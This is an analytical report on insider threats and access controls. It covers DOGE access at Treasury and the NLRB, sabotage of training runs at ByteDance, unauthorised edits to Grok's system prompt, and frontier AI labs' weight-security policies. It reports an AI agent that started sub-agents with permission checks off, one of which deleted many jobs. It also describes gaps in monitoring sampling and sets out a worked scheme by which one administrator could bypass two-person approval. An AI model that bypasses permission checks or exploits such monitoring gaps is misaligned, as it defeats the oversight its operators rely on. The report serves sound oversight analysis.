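Treasury OIG checked 20 users of the payment systems and found that staff had followed the access procedures for 19. The exception was a Treasury employee who had not gone through the bureau's normal onboarding. Based on the dates, this was almost certainly Elez. The sample is small, but it suggests that staff usually followed the procedures and set them aside for a user whom leadership wanted to give access quickly.

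### Berulis's allegations about the Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board, an independent agency that runs union elections and handles complaints against employers and unions. On 14 April 2025, his lawyers sent his sworn declaration to the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. The declaration appears in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). Like Snowden, Berulis is a contested whistleblower, but he gave his evidence to Congress at the same time as he spoke to the press.

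The Board rents its cloud from Microsoft, which calls a customer's whole set of accounts and resources a tenant. Berulis said the highest role he could request lasted at most an hour and required a reason and somebody's approval. He alleges that DOGE staff were to receive "tenant owner" accounts, with more access than the Board's chief information officer. Someone with such an account could read or alter any data, hide resources from other administrators, and restrict, redirect or remove logs. The Board already had limited roles for auditors, but Berulis says his superiors would not discuss using them.

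| Berulis's allegation | His basis for it | The Board's position and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE staff were to get "tenant owner" accounts | A call from an assistant chief information officer on 3 March | The Board denies that DOGE asked for or received access |
| Staff were to keep no record of creating the accounts | The same call | The same denial |
| Somebody switched off monitoring and weakened login checks | Settings he saw himself | The Board says there was no breach; he could not tell who had changed them |
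| About 10 gigabytes left the case management system and probably the network | Unusual outgoing traffic, with no matching incoming traffic | The Board says there was no breach; he could not identify the files |
| Officials stopped a report to the federal cyber response team | An instruction passed to him and the head of security in early April | The Board says it investigated his concerns itself |

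The first two allegations are second-hand, since Berulis did not claim to have heard DOGE staff make these demands. Krebs on Security (2025) described the accounts as exempt from logging that would record everything their users did. In his declaration, Berulis alleged only that staff were told not to record the accounts' creation.

Berulis also alleges that someone with a Russian internet address tried to log in more than 20 times, apparently with the correct password for a newly created account. A rule against foreign logins blocked the attempts. An address is weak evidence of where a person is, as Sharp's use of a VPN at Ubiquiti showed.

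Other evidence gives the disclosure some support. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) found internal documents that corroborated it, and 11 technical experts reviewed it. Berulis said somebody had downloaded three packages of code the Board did not use. Krebs on Security later found that one was remarkably similar to a program Elez had published in January 2025. This hints at a link to DOGE, though anyone could have downloaded Elez's program once it was published.

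Berulis acknowledged in writing that it was "impossible to definitively prove" what data had left. The Board had no mature system for detecting insider threats, and nobody routinely reviewed its many generic administrator accounts. Some of the missing records may therefore reflect poor monitoring that predated DOGE, but poor monitoring doesn't easily explain why login rules that had been in place for over a year changed without documentation.

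### What investigators have checked

The Board's acting press secretary told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. Board officials later told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April 2025, the day after Berulis's disclosure. The White House's reply to NPR (2025) described DOGE's work against waste as public "across the Executive Branch, including the NLRB". That seems inconsistent with the Board's account, but it may just have been loose wording.

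On 16 April, the National Labor Relations Board agreed to take two DOGE staff part-time. Staff learned by email that the agency "will comply with DOGE's requests for access and information" (quoted in WBHM's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency*). According to GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), the two asked for access to seven human resources systems, and the Board approved two of the requests. They never collected their laptops, and GAO found no logins to their main network accounts before their assignment ended on 25 July.

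Even the access the Board says it approved was considerable. In one system, the first employee could create accounts and set other people's access. In another, the same employee could both submit and approve changes to staff pay. Unless the software stopped people from approving their own requests, this removed the separation of duties.

GAO did not examine anything before 16 April, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the Board's inspector general. Its findings therefore neither confirm nor refute Berulis's claims about March. RedState's *Months of DOGE Panic, Zero Evidence* (2026) acknowledged that the audit covered a limited period but still treated it as undermining his story.

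Some critics also overstated their case. Wired, quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), noted that the Board had deleted the DOGE staff's system accounts in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them, and concluded that GAO had no way to confirm what officials had said. The deletion did prevent GAO from checking how much access each account had. But the Board had kept the main accounts needed to reach the other systems, and GAO checked the logs for those accounts itself.

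The inspector general's investigation matters most because it covers March. It had begun by May 2025 (NPR, 2025), and Wired described it as still open in July 2026. The summary of published work in the NLRB OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which runs to the end of March 2026, mentions no report on DOGE. No findings appeared to be public by early October 2026, so the central allegations remained unproven and the Board's denial untested.

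### Who may order an exception

The government's case starts from the fact that voters elect the president, who is responsible for what federal agencies do. If career staff could keep his appointees from seeing an agency's records, they would hold a power nobody elected them to use. Gioeli swore that he and his colleagues had found no bureau policy barring political appointees from the payment systems. The argument is weaker for the Labor Relations Board, because Congress created it as an independent agency.

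The government also argues that outsiders need broad access because waste is hard to see from inside any one system. Treasury OIG's audit gives this some support. In two months, the bureau made more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. Since 2004, it had never checked payments from its international system against the government's list of debtors.

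The auditors found no evidence of fraud, and many of the payments may have been proper, so these figures do not show that the money was wasted. The auditors found the problems through an ordinary audit, partly by asking bureau staff to run searches. Their findings support a thorough review of the systems, but not exempting the reviewers from the security rules.

Critics reply that the law also binds the people who give the orders. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies disclose personal records, and a 2014 law requires each agency to run an information security programme. An executive order can't repeal either law. The states that sued the Treasury argued that DOGE staff had no legal authority to use its payment systems and might disrupt payments or weaken security.

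The critics are more convincing when they question the extent and conditions of DOGE's access than when they claim it had no authority. A president may be entitled to have the payment systems examined, but an examiner may still need only limited access and have to complete security training. Staff could have examined the systems and met the security requirements by completing the checks first, though this would have caused some delay.

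The administration could stop payments without write access, which was the subject of much of the public argument. Deccan Herald reports that the Treasury created a process to help stop payments the administration wanted to block. Officials who could see the payments could then order staff to hold them.

### Why subordinates' approval is a weak check

Elez's write access formally required three people: a requester, an approver and an administrator. But one official could be enough if all three had to obey that official. For a time, Krause was responsible for the duties of the Fiscal Assistant Secretary, who oversees the bureau. Staff who limited or monitored the DOGE team's access could therefore end up answering to one of its members.

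The bureau's career staff could not realistically veto the project, but they could negotiate its terms, and those terms restricted what Elez could do. GAO found that he tried to connect a removable drive to his laptop, which blocked it. His copies of the source code stayed separate from the live systems.

Berulis describes a harsher version at the Labor Relations Board, where superiors allegedly told staff to hand over any account DOGE requested and not to resist. An administrator who receives such an order has little time to decide whether it is lawful. They may lose their job for refusing, and they may fear being prosecuted as Terry Childs was, although Childs was not resisting an unlawful order. Executives of AI companies could put their staff in the same position.

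### What courts and outside auditors could do

An agency's leaders must obey a court order. The states sued in New York on 7 February 2025, and a judge blocked the DOGE team's access the next day. On 21 February, the court issued a preliminary injunction against giving access to people without proper vetting and security clearances, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems*. The court acted faster and more forcefully than the bureau's staff could have. But Elez had resigned two days before the first order, and a court could not undo the email he had already sent.

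The injunction only delayed the DOGE team's return. The Treasury had already appointed Ryan Wunderly to do much the same job as Elez, and its *Status Report* (2025) gave its grounds for asking the court to let him start. On 11 April, the court allowed access again under specific conditions. It modified the injunction in May, and the government appealed in July. In effect, the court made the Treasury complete checks it had skipped for Elez.

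Auditors work more slowly. GAO published its Treasury findings almost 15 months after Elez left. It answers to Congress, so the officials it examines cannot order it to stop. However, it can only recommend changes. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and did not say whether it accepted the other three.

Inspectors general are more vulnerable because they work inside the agencies they examine. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes mass firings and cancelled reports that have reduced government oversight. The Treasury's Office of Inspector General still published findings that embarrassed the department.

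All these bodies depend on records that the people under investigation cannot remove. Auditors used the Treasury's logs to date the write access to within a day and correct a sworn statement. At the Labor Relations Board, Berulis says the logs for the crucial days in March were missing and the connection records his colleagues asked for could not be retrieved. Microsoft may have kept its own records that would show whether anyone created "tenant owner" accounts that month. If it did not, the inspector general may have to rely mainly on what Board staff remember.

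## Unauthorised changes inside AI companies: ByteDance, 2024, and xAI, 2025

People at two AI companies used access they already had to change a shared system without permission. In 2024, an intern named Tian Keyu interfered with colleagues' training of AI models at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In February and again in May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions given to its chatbot Grok without approval.

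Nobody has shown that either Tian or whoever changed Grok's instructions was formally an administrator. The cases are still relevant because one person could alter a system that many others relied on. A count of the smallest sufficient group has to include everyone who can make such changes, whatever their job title.

### Training runs and system prompts

To train an AI model, software shows it batches of examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and slightly adjusts the model's weights. A large training run repeats this for days or weeks on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers usually share these machines and much of the software on them. Anyone who can alter the software, the data or the settings can stop a run, or let it continue but make the model learn badly.

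A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a finished model at the start of every conversation. Users don't normally see it. An edit needs no retraining, so it can change the model's answers to everyone within minutes, and the company can reverse it just as quickly.

The public may notice a bad system prompt within hours because the chatbot starts behaving oddly. Sabotage of a training run is easier to mistake for an ordinary fault, since broken hardware, bad data and programming errors also make large runs fail. Removing the malicious code doesn't recover the lost computing time or repair a model that bad updates have already damaged.

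### ByteDance's intern

On 18 October 2024, a report of a security lapse in ByteDance's AI department circulated on the messaging service WeChat. ByteDance replied that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern had worked on the company's advertising technology team.

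ByteDance said the intern had disrupted a research project but not its commercial projects, online business or large models, according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. It had also reported him to his university and an industry body. According to TechNode (2024), online posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, and ByteDance called these claims exaggerated.

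A month later, news broke that ByteDance was suing Tian in Beijing's Haidian District for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters noted that it was unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for so much (*ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, The Star, 2024). According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

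ByteDance told the public that the harm was limited while asking a court for more than $1 million. The two positions are compatible, because staff time and computing for a single research project can cost that much. But the company had reason to minimise the damage in public and emphasise it in court.

While the lawsuit was pending, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Yicai Global reported that his department at ByteDance had published it with Peking University.

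### Five interventions or four months

Tian gave his side on a podcast in October 2026, after founding an AI company that had raised nearly $30 million. Former colleagues then circulated a document disputing much of what he said. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), compares the two versions.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
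| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five interventions in roughly ten days | Four months |
| Work affected | One team's research project | Another intern's experiments | A research project using up to 100 GPUs, then Goku, a larger video-generation project |
| What he did | Tampered with code | Used a program, written with GPT's help, to stop or freeze jobs | Altered code that training jobs relied on |

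The figures of ten days and four months may differ partly because they count different things. Stopping a job by hand disrupts it once, but altered code keeps running after its author logs out, as Daniel Rhyne's scheduled tasks did at Messer. A few interventions could therefore have caused months of trouble if Tian left code behind, though he denies any sustained attack. His colleagues may also be blaming him for some ordinary faults, since it is hard to tell afterwards which failures were sabotage.

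The colleagues say training problems were frequent from May to July. They read logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. Some faults came and went, so when a run recovered, the team couldn't be sure that anyone had fixed the fault. The colleagues also say Tian took part in meetings about the problems. If so, he could hear what they suspected, as Nickolas Sharp could on Ubiquiti's response team.

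On 30 July, according to the document, somebody investigating a fault found altered code on one machine. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, the team found files in Tian's personal directory that looked designed to disrupt training. These files are important evidence because the login records prove only that he had been on the machine. Tian says that when he was found out, he quickly lost access to the whole system, including the office messaging service.

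Three named people vouched for the document, and 凤凰网 found public evidence that they had worked at ByteDance, so they probably knew the projects. But they were also among those whose work Tian had disrupted, and they wrote partly to warn his investors. Tian has his own company to protect. Their account is more specific than his, and ByteDance could presumably check it against its own records. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims by 13 October 2026.

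The accounts also differ on whether this was "poisoning", as Chinese media have called it. In AI security, the term usually means corrupting a model's training data so that it learns something wrong. Tian rejects the term, and stopping a job would not fit that definition. The colleagues say some of the files dealt with how the software selected training examples and updated the model. Code like that could change what a model learns without stopping the run. But the colleagues describe disrupted training, and there is no public evidence that he gave any model a hidden behaviour.

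### Motive and judgment

Tian says that he had enough GPUs and that he was angry at a newer intern who kept stopping other people's programs while the group's leader did nothing about it. But IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that Tian hoped to free computing power for other researchers. The quarrel was therefore at least partly about computing power, as ByteDance had alleged, even if he didn't want it for himself.

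His defence makes ByteDance's controls look worse because, if it is true, at least two interns could stop other people's training jobs, and the only remedy was to complain to a manager. Dismissing one intern would not have fixed that. The company could have let each researcher control only their own jobs, and automatically checked shared code against an approved copy before every run.

The colleagues also allege that Tian invited team members to test a model he had supposedly trained, but actually gave them PixArt, a freely available one. They say he made the system add a word to every request so that nobody would get matching pictures by trying the same request on PixArt. Tian had not answered these allegations, and they are unproven, but people who see only a model's output do depend on whoever installed it to tell them which model they are using.

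The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. According to some reports, he also forfeited all his intern pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of that pay plus some legal costs, so those reports may count the same money twice. He accepts the award, but ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026.

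In *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, on the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) takes the finding of breach of contract to mean that Tian Keyu's conduct was not criminal. The finding doesn't establish that, because a court hearing a contract claim doesn't have to decide whether there was a crime.

### An old login at another Beijing company

Damaging AI models can lead to prison in China, as a case that ended in 2026 shows. An engineer surnamed Wang worked on AI-generated short dramas at a Beijing technology company. In the summer of 2024, the company moved his department's files to a new group of servers. It told staff they no longer had permission to use the old servers, and all of them acknowledged the message. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that Wang's old username and password still worked on 3 September.

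He logged in, opened the folder of the department that made AI games, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models the company had developed and their training data.

星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong report citing China's national prosecutors, adds that he ran the deletion with the highest administrator privileges. He was employed as an algorithm engineer, but those privileges let him destroy other people's work on the servers. The company had changed its policy but not the access rule. Opexus made a similar mistake when it dismissed Muneeb Akhter and left his account open.

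Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the data to make room for that person's model. More than a month after the deletion, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. A court sentenced him in March 2026 to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal on 26 June.

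### Grok's instructions in February 2025

In February 2025, a user of the social network X posted screenshots of Grok's system prompt. According to VentureBeat, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owned both xAI and X and was working for Trump's administration at the time.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He described the employee as a former OpenAI worker who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said the change was "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and Futurism's *Get Grokked* confirmed that the prompt no longer contained it.

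Babuschkin may have been right about the employee, but his explanation also exposed a weakness at xAI, where one employee could change Grok's responses for all users without anyone else's approval. A company that relies on its culture to prevent this needs every new employee to absorb that culture before getting access.

Outsiders discovered this change because they could obtain the prompt. They could read the instruction in it, but they had only Babuschkin's account of who had added it and why.

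### Grok's instructions in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when a user tried to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok replied with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

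404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) appeared before xAI explained the cause. From the replies alone, outsiders could only guess whether the fault was in the system prompt, the training or something else. Asking Grok didn't help, because a chatbot has no inside information about its operator's decisions unless somebody supplies it. When a user asked why Grok's replies were disappearing, it suggested that X's moderation policies were probably responsible, SpaceDaily reported.

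xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said broke its policies. The company also admitted that the change had bypassed its normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*.

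That admission makes the May change more worrying than the February one. This time xAI says it had a review process and somebody got round it, but it didn't explain how. The person may have had the power to skip review, used an emergency route, or found a way to edit the live prompt directly. Each of these would need a different fix, but in all of them somebody could change the prompt without the required review.

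The company did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't reveal what had happened to them. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had publicly accused some of the country's politicians of promoting the genocide of white people, so it was natural to suspect that he was involved, but his opinions are not evidence that he made or ordered the change. xAI had the records that could show who did, but no outside body has published a check of them. At Ubiquiti, by contrast, GitHub's records helped investigators trace the theft to Sharp's house.

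### Whether xAI's remedies worked

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could read and comment on each change (IT-Online quotes the statement). It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

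xAI did publish the prompts. Less than two months later, it gave Grok new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported the reaction on 8 July. xAI appears to have made this change deliberately, so a ban on unreviewed edits would probably not have prevented it.

The same day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code that supplied instructions to the model. It said outdated code had made Grok too likely to copy the views in users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the update had been live for 16 hours. xAI did not call this update unauthorised. Either reviewers missed the danger under the new, stronger review process, or that process did not cover all the code that could change Grok's instructions.

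Sixteen hours is also a long time for a company that had promised constant monitoring. The team may have noticed the posts earlier and needed time to find the cause, but it could have switched off Grok's replies on X while it investigated.

Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if Grok receives the published text. Outsiders can compare Grok's behaviour with the text and sometimes get it to output its instructions, but neither method is conclusive. A change made directly to the live system might not appear on GitHub. To rule that out, someone independent of xAI would have to compare the published prompt with the one running on its servers, and do so again after each update.

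## What frontier AI developers' controls cover and leave open

An insider at an AI company might alter a system prompt, and an administrator may also be able to reach the model weights, the safeguards on the company's own use of its models, the training runs and the usage logs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough since 2024 to show how its stated protection against insiders has changed, but it has published less about who can change its access rules.

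### What an administrator could reach

Anyone who can read a model's weight files can copy them, and the company can't recall the copy. The thief can run the model without the company's filters, or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. An administrator who can also write to the files could swap in altered weights, and customers would be using a different model without knowing it.

Somebody can misuse a model without stealing it. Developers use classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests such as help with making a biological weapon, but they turn these off for some staff and testers. A list in the system's settings determines who gets the unfiltered model. An administrator who adds a person to that list gives them much of what a thief would want, without a large file leaving the company.

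Interfering with a training run can do longer-lasting damage. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance accused him of writing code that affected how the software chose training examples. Someone with similar access and more patience might give the next model a hidden behaviour that would remain after the company closed their account.

Usage logs record what staff and their AI agents ask the models to do. Anyone who can switch off these logs or shorten how long they are kept can hide other kinds of misuse, as Nickolas Sharp tried to do at Ubiquiti. How much of this one administrator can reach depends on how the company divides the work, and outsiders rarely learn how it does so.

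### The insiders Anthropic left out in May 2025

To meet its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard for more capable models in 2025, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights. The standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders who had no link to a state.

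Anthropic defined an insider as "sophisticated" if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them, and as "basic" otherwise. The definitions depend on access and ignore skill, so a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. An administrator of those systems almost certainly counts as sophisticated, and Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders.

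Anthropic gave two reasons. With biological and chemical weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, was a more likely route than theft. The relatively few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly affect that risk. With models that could automate AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

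The first reason is incomplete because an insider who steals the weights might publish them, which would give everyone a model without safeguards. One person could do this, and having few capable employees makes such a theft less likely but no less harmful. The second reason is better, though an administrator who can loosen the restrictions on internal AI systems could make it easier for those systems to commit sabotage.

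Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, and critics complained that it had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. How much the change weakened the standard depends on how many employees could request access, a number Anthropic did not disclose in the footnote.

The standard no longer required Anthropic to show that its security measures would stop a person with access to the weights, but some of those measures still restrict such people. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 lists two-party authorisation and change management as examples.

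### What replaced the 2025 standard

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its safety, instead of listing the controls that future models would need, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid. It still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections already in place, which the company says it will maintain or improve.

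*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, reports that those protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that it does not meet the higher standard of protecting against these attackers and wrote that no other frontier developer does either.

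The new policy sets a much higher standard for future models. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use the systems to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as on its most privileged technical staff. These controls would cover both rogue administrators and executives who give administrators orders.

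This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument of this kind or no longer has the lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Neither promise applies if the race is close and a relevant competitor lacks strong protections.

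Anthropic's plan relies more on watching insiders than on restricting them. The company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for signs of wrongdoing by people or other AI systems. In its roadmap, Anthropic targets 1 January 2027 for this and 1 July 2027 for a broad set of security improvements. It thinks its models might be able to automate research as soon as early 2027, so some of the improvements could arrive after the capability they are meant to protect. The company calls these dates public goals and does not treat them as hard commitments.

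Some of the planned work would make tampering harder to hide. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. A finished version might expose an insider who had secretly swapped one model for another. While building the prototype, the company began attaching digital signatures to all text passing between its internal systems and its models, so that software can detect changes. This check caught one harmless glitch.

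Anthropic has also tried a research environment cut off from outside networks, but put little effort into the physical security such an environment would need. This gap matters because the NSA's auditors found that staff could reach unlocked server racks even in rooms under a two-person rule. Datacentre security is now among Anthropic's goals for July 2027.

### Who approves access, and who can change the rule

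Anthropic's basic method for protecting its model weights is to give nobody permanent access. In a post on frontier model security, it describes a design in which an employee who needs to enter a critical system asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason. The company argues that even small AI laboratories can afford this. The design makes stolen passwords less useful, because an account can do little until somebody approves a request.

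In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. To access model weights, an employee would need a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval, and would receive only the permissions the task required. It also planned to set up fake weights that employees would have no legitimate reason to open.

Two items on the list deal with changes to the rules. Anthropic planned to describe all new production infrastructure in code and to have the security team review infrastructure changes. An engineer would edit a text file describing a server's configuration, and software would apply it, so somebody else could read the change first. The security team would notice any change to the list of people who may approve access to the weights if that list is in those files, but may miss it if the list is in a separate program with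 its own settings page. The plan does not specify where the approver list would be kept or who could switch off the review.

By August 2026 Anthropic had listed ten controls on its model weights, according to ai.rud.is. They include two-party approval, hourly login checks for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but redacted the caveats and any indication of which controls they apply to. Two-party approval may therefore have an undisclosed exception. The redactions protect the company from outsiders but probably protect it less from administrators, who are likely to know the exceptions already.

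Anthropic's policy, roadmap and list of planned controls do not mention emergency access. The company may well have a careful procedure that it prefers not to reveal to attackers, but an outsider would need to know about it to count the people who could reach the weights.

OpenAI published a similar description, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, in June 2024. Employees needed approval from more than one person to access the storage that held model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expired. The important question there too was who could edit the approval policies. OpenAI may have changed the system considerably since publishing this.

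In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, identifies protection of model weights as a common element of the policies it compared, which include those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. METR defines this as preventing access by "unauthorized actors". That wording fits an outside thief better than an administrator, who is authorised to use the system and may be able to authorise other people.

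### Gaps that Anthropic disclosed

The incidents in the August 2026 report are more useful than its list of controls. In one, an employee gave an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs.

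Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs disappeared, much as Messer's administrators learned of Daniel Rhyne's attack from the password resets. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists the incident under the heading "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but when Anthropic wrote its own risk report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all usage on sensitive clusters.

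In the second incident, from May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers used models whose biological weapons classifiers did not block anything. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that hired them, exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the usual reviewers had no record to check.

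Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. It flagged 62 that did not come from authorised safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. That is reassuring only because the transcripts survived. Nobody appears to have intended harm, but as at Ubiquiti, the remedy is to keep the record out of reach of anyone who can disable the safeguard.

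Contractors also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they took no model weights.

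Even where Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, it often checked only a small sample. For one large category of requests in which a model could use tools, it sampled 0.2 percent. If the software picks requests independently at that rate, and an insider makes 100 harmful requests, the chance that it samples at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). At the 25 percent rate Anthropic used for some coding agents, the chance is 94 percent for ten requests. Somebody must still recognise a sampled request as harmful, and the company passed only about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

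A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An administrator who did so deliberately would be harder to stop, particularly if they also maintained the controls.

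### What outside bodies ask for

The scale that developers most often use to describe their security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report published by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

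*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account. If Anthropic does not claim to stop insiders who have access to the weights, it is claiming less than level 3 security against the most dangerous insiders, however well it protects against criminals. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4, again as a goal for the industry.

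Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used the same scale. It recommended level 2 for models that could help people make biological weapons and level 4 for those that could fully automate AI research. A single number makes companies easier to compare, but it can hide a weak point. A company might have excellent defences against foreign hackers and still let one administrator edit the approver list.

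California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It does not require two approvals or any other particular control, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak system. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the protection of weights and the risk of sabotage by AI. It is separate from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary.

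The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders among them. A signatory would find it hard to justify excluding every employee with access to the weights. The code also recommends background checks for people who could access the weights, but that precaution failed at Opexus.

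The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but an auditor could still help if the company lets them try to change an access rule alone and see whether anything stops them. Reading the company's policy would not reveal whether the controls work, as the NSA's auditors found when they compared completed initiatives with actual practice.

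Members of Congress can also question a company by letter, though a letter cannot compel an answer. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents involving its models, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions it thought the company had not fully answered. One was whether the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 runs were the only ones.

### Counting the people: an example

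Suppose an AI company has five administrators. Anyone who wants to read the model weights needs approval from two people on an approver list, which contains all five. Each administrator can edit the list and delete log entries. Any of them can also open the digital vault where the company keeps an emergency password that overrides every rule.

An administrator who controls the approver list and the logs can, acting alone, get around a requirement that two people approve any copying of model weights. She adds two accounts she has created to the list, approves her own request from both, copies the weights, and deletes the accounts and the log entries. The requirement would still stop an ordinary employee.

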